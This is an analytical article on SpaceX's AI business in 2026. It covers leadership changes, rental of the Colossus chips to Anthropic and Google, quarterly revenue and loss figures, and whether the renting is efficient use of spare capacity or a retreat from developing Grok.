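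The top managers were more stable. Nicolls was still president in late 2026, and Michael Truell of Cursor was chief product officer. Turnover continued below them, particularly among the leaders of the coding work. Musk had said in February that he wanted a structure suited to a larger company, but by December the division had not gone more than a few months without another reorganisation or round of layoffs.

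### Renting out Colossus

SpaceX rents the chips in Colossus to other companies. It provides the buildings, electricity, cooling and network, and customers run their own models. According to ICT Business, the customers include Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open models.

The sums are enormous compared with what the AI segment earned before. At full capacity, Anthropic would reportedly pay about $3.1 billion a month and Google $920 million. One month's rent from Anthropic would nearly equal the segment's revenue for the whole of 2025, which was $3.2 billion. One month's rent from Google would exceed its revenue for the first three months of 2026. Together, the two contracts would bring in:

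($3.1 billion + $0.92 billion) × 3 ≈ $12.1 billion a quarter

The effect on the accounts was quick:

| AI segment | Revenue | Operating loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole of 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $818 million | $2.47 billion | $7.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | — | — |

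Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue was about three and a half times as high as a year earlier. The segment lost about 51 cents per dollar of revenue, down from $3.02 in the first quarter.

In the third quarter, AI overtook Starlink as SpaceX's largest source of revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, the Cursor acquisition and Grok. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that SpaceX's total revenue more than doubled to $14.6 billion. AI supplied slightly more than half of that.

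A rough calculation shows how much of the $7.6 billion probably came from rent:

1. X and Grok brought in most of the $818 million in the first quarter, before most of the rental income began. Assume they earned about $0.8 billion again.
2. SpaceX owned Cursor for 48 days of the third quarter. At the $3 billion a year that Cursor was earning in April, that is about $0.4 billion.
3. The rest is $7.6 billion − $0.8 billion − $0.4 billion = $6.4 billion, or 84% of the total.

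This estimate may be too high, because Grok and Cursor were probably both growing. But even if X, Grok and Cursor had all doubled their earnings, $5.2 billion, or 68%, would still be left. Rent was therefore almost certainly the largest part of the AI business, even though the customers were probably paying only about half the full monthly rates.

The operating profit was for the whole SpaceX group, so it does not prove that the AI segment made a profit. It was SpaceX's first as a public company, but this was only its second quarterly report since listing. SpaceX had also come close to an operating profit in the second quarter, when Starlink's $1.7 billion operating profit almost covered losses of $1.3 billion in AI and $542 million in rockets.

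Construction also costs more than the rent brings in. The segment spent $15.8 billion on equipment and buildings in the second quarter, more than in all of 2025. At that pace it would spend about $63 billion a year. The two contracts would bring in about $48 billion a year at the full rate, before SpaceX paid for electricity or staff.

Investors were worried about this in August. SpaceX's shares fell more than 7% in late trading after the second-quarter results, and they had already lost about half their peak value of $211, according to Fortune (2026). That put them at around $105, below the listing price of $135. The lower price meant it had to issue more shares to buy Cursor.

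### A sound use of spare capacity, or a retreat?

The business case for renting out chips that Grok doesn't need is strong, because a chip loses value at much the same rate whether it is in use or idle. If each chip cost $30,000 and lasted five years, 200,000 idle chips would lose $1.2 billion in value a year.

xAI had also been using its chips inefficiently. Suppose that Anthropic could get 40% of a chip's maximum speed and xAI only 20%. If both companies valued the useful work equally, the chip would be worth twice as much to Anthropic, and a rent anywhere between the two values would leave both better off. Those percentages are invented, but Nicolls's complaint in April about xAI's training performance suggests that the difference could have been large. The rent also helps to pay for training Grok.

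A company that rents computers to competitors has not necessarily given up on its own models. Google has long rented computing capacity to other AI developers while building its own models, which overtook Grok in the autumn. Amazon and Microsoft also run large cloud businesses alongside their own AI research.

SpaceX's position is more awkward because its biggest customer is also the company it most needs to beat. Anthropic would pay about 77% of the combined rent, and its coding agent was the one Grok failed to match in July. Every chip that runs Claude is unavailable for Grok, and it helps Anthropic to serve more customers and train better models. SpaceX gains from the deal only if:

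rent > value of the chips for Grok + harm from a stronger Anthropic

Anthropic could have found at least some of the capacity elsewhere, which limits the harm. But advanced chips were scarce in 2026, so it might have had to wait longer or pay more.

Another risk is that SpaceX depends on a few customers. ICT Business reports that SpaceX signed $14.1 billion of cloud contracts in the second quarter. That equals only about three and a half months of rent from Anthropic and Google at the full rate. SpaceX may have signed more later, or the customers may have firmly committed to only part of the total. A large AI data centre takes years to pay for itself, so SpaceX would be left with very expensive idle machines if Anthropic built its own data centres and stopped renting.

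The evidence from the spring and summer suggests that SpaceX was renting out computers to make good use of spare capacity, not because it was retreating. Over the same period, it released better versions of Grok every few weeks, trained a larger base model and bought Cursor.

By the autumn, the evidence for a retreat was stronger. Grok had dropped out of the top six on the main independent index, the Imagine team had lost most of its staff, and SpaceX was earning several times as much from renting out computing capacity as from Grok, X and Cursor combined. SpaceX's heavy capital spending doesn't show whether it was retreating, because it could be building for its tenants. The most useful figure would be the share of Colossus still used to train Grok. If that share was falling, SpaceX was shifting from developing its own AI to renting capacity to its competitors, even if it kept releasing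 new versions of Grok.
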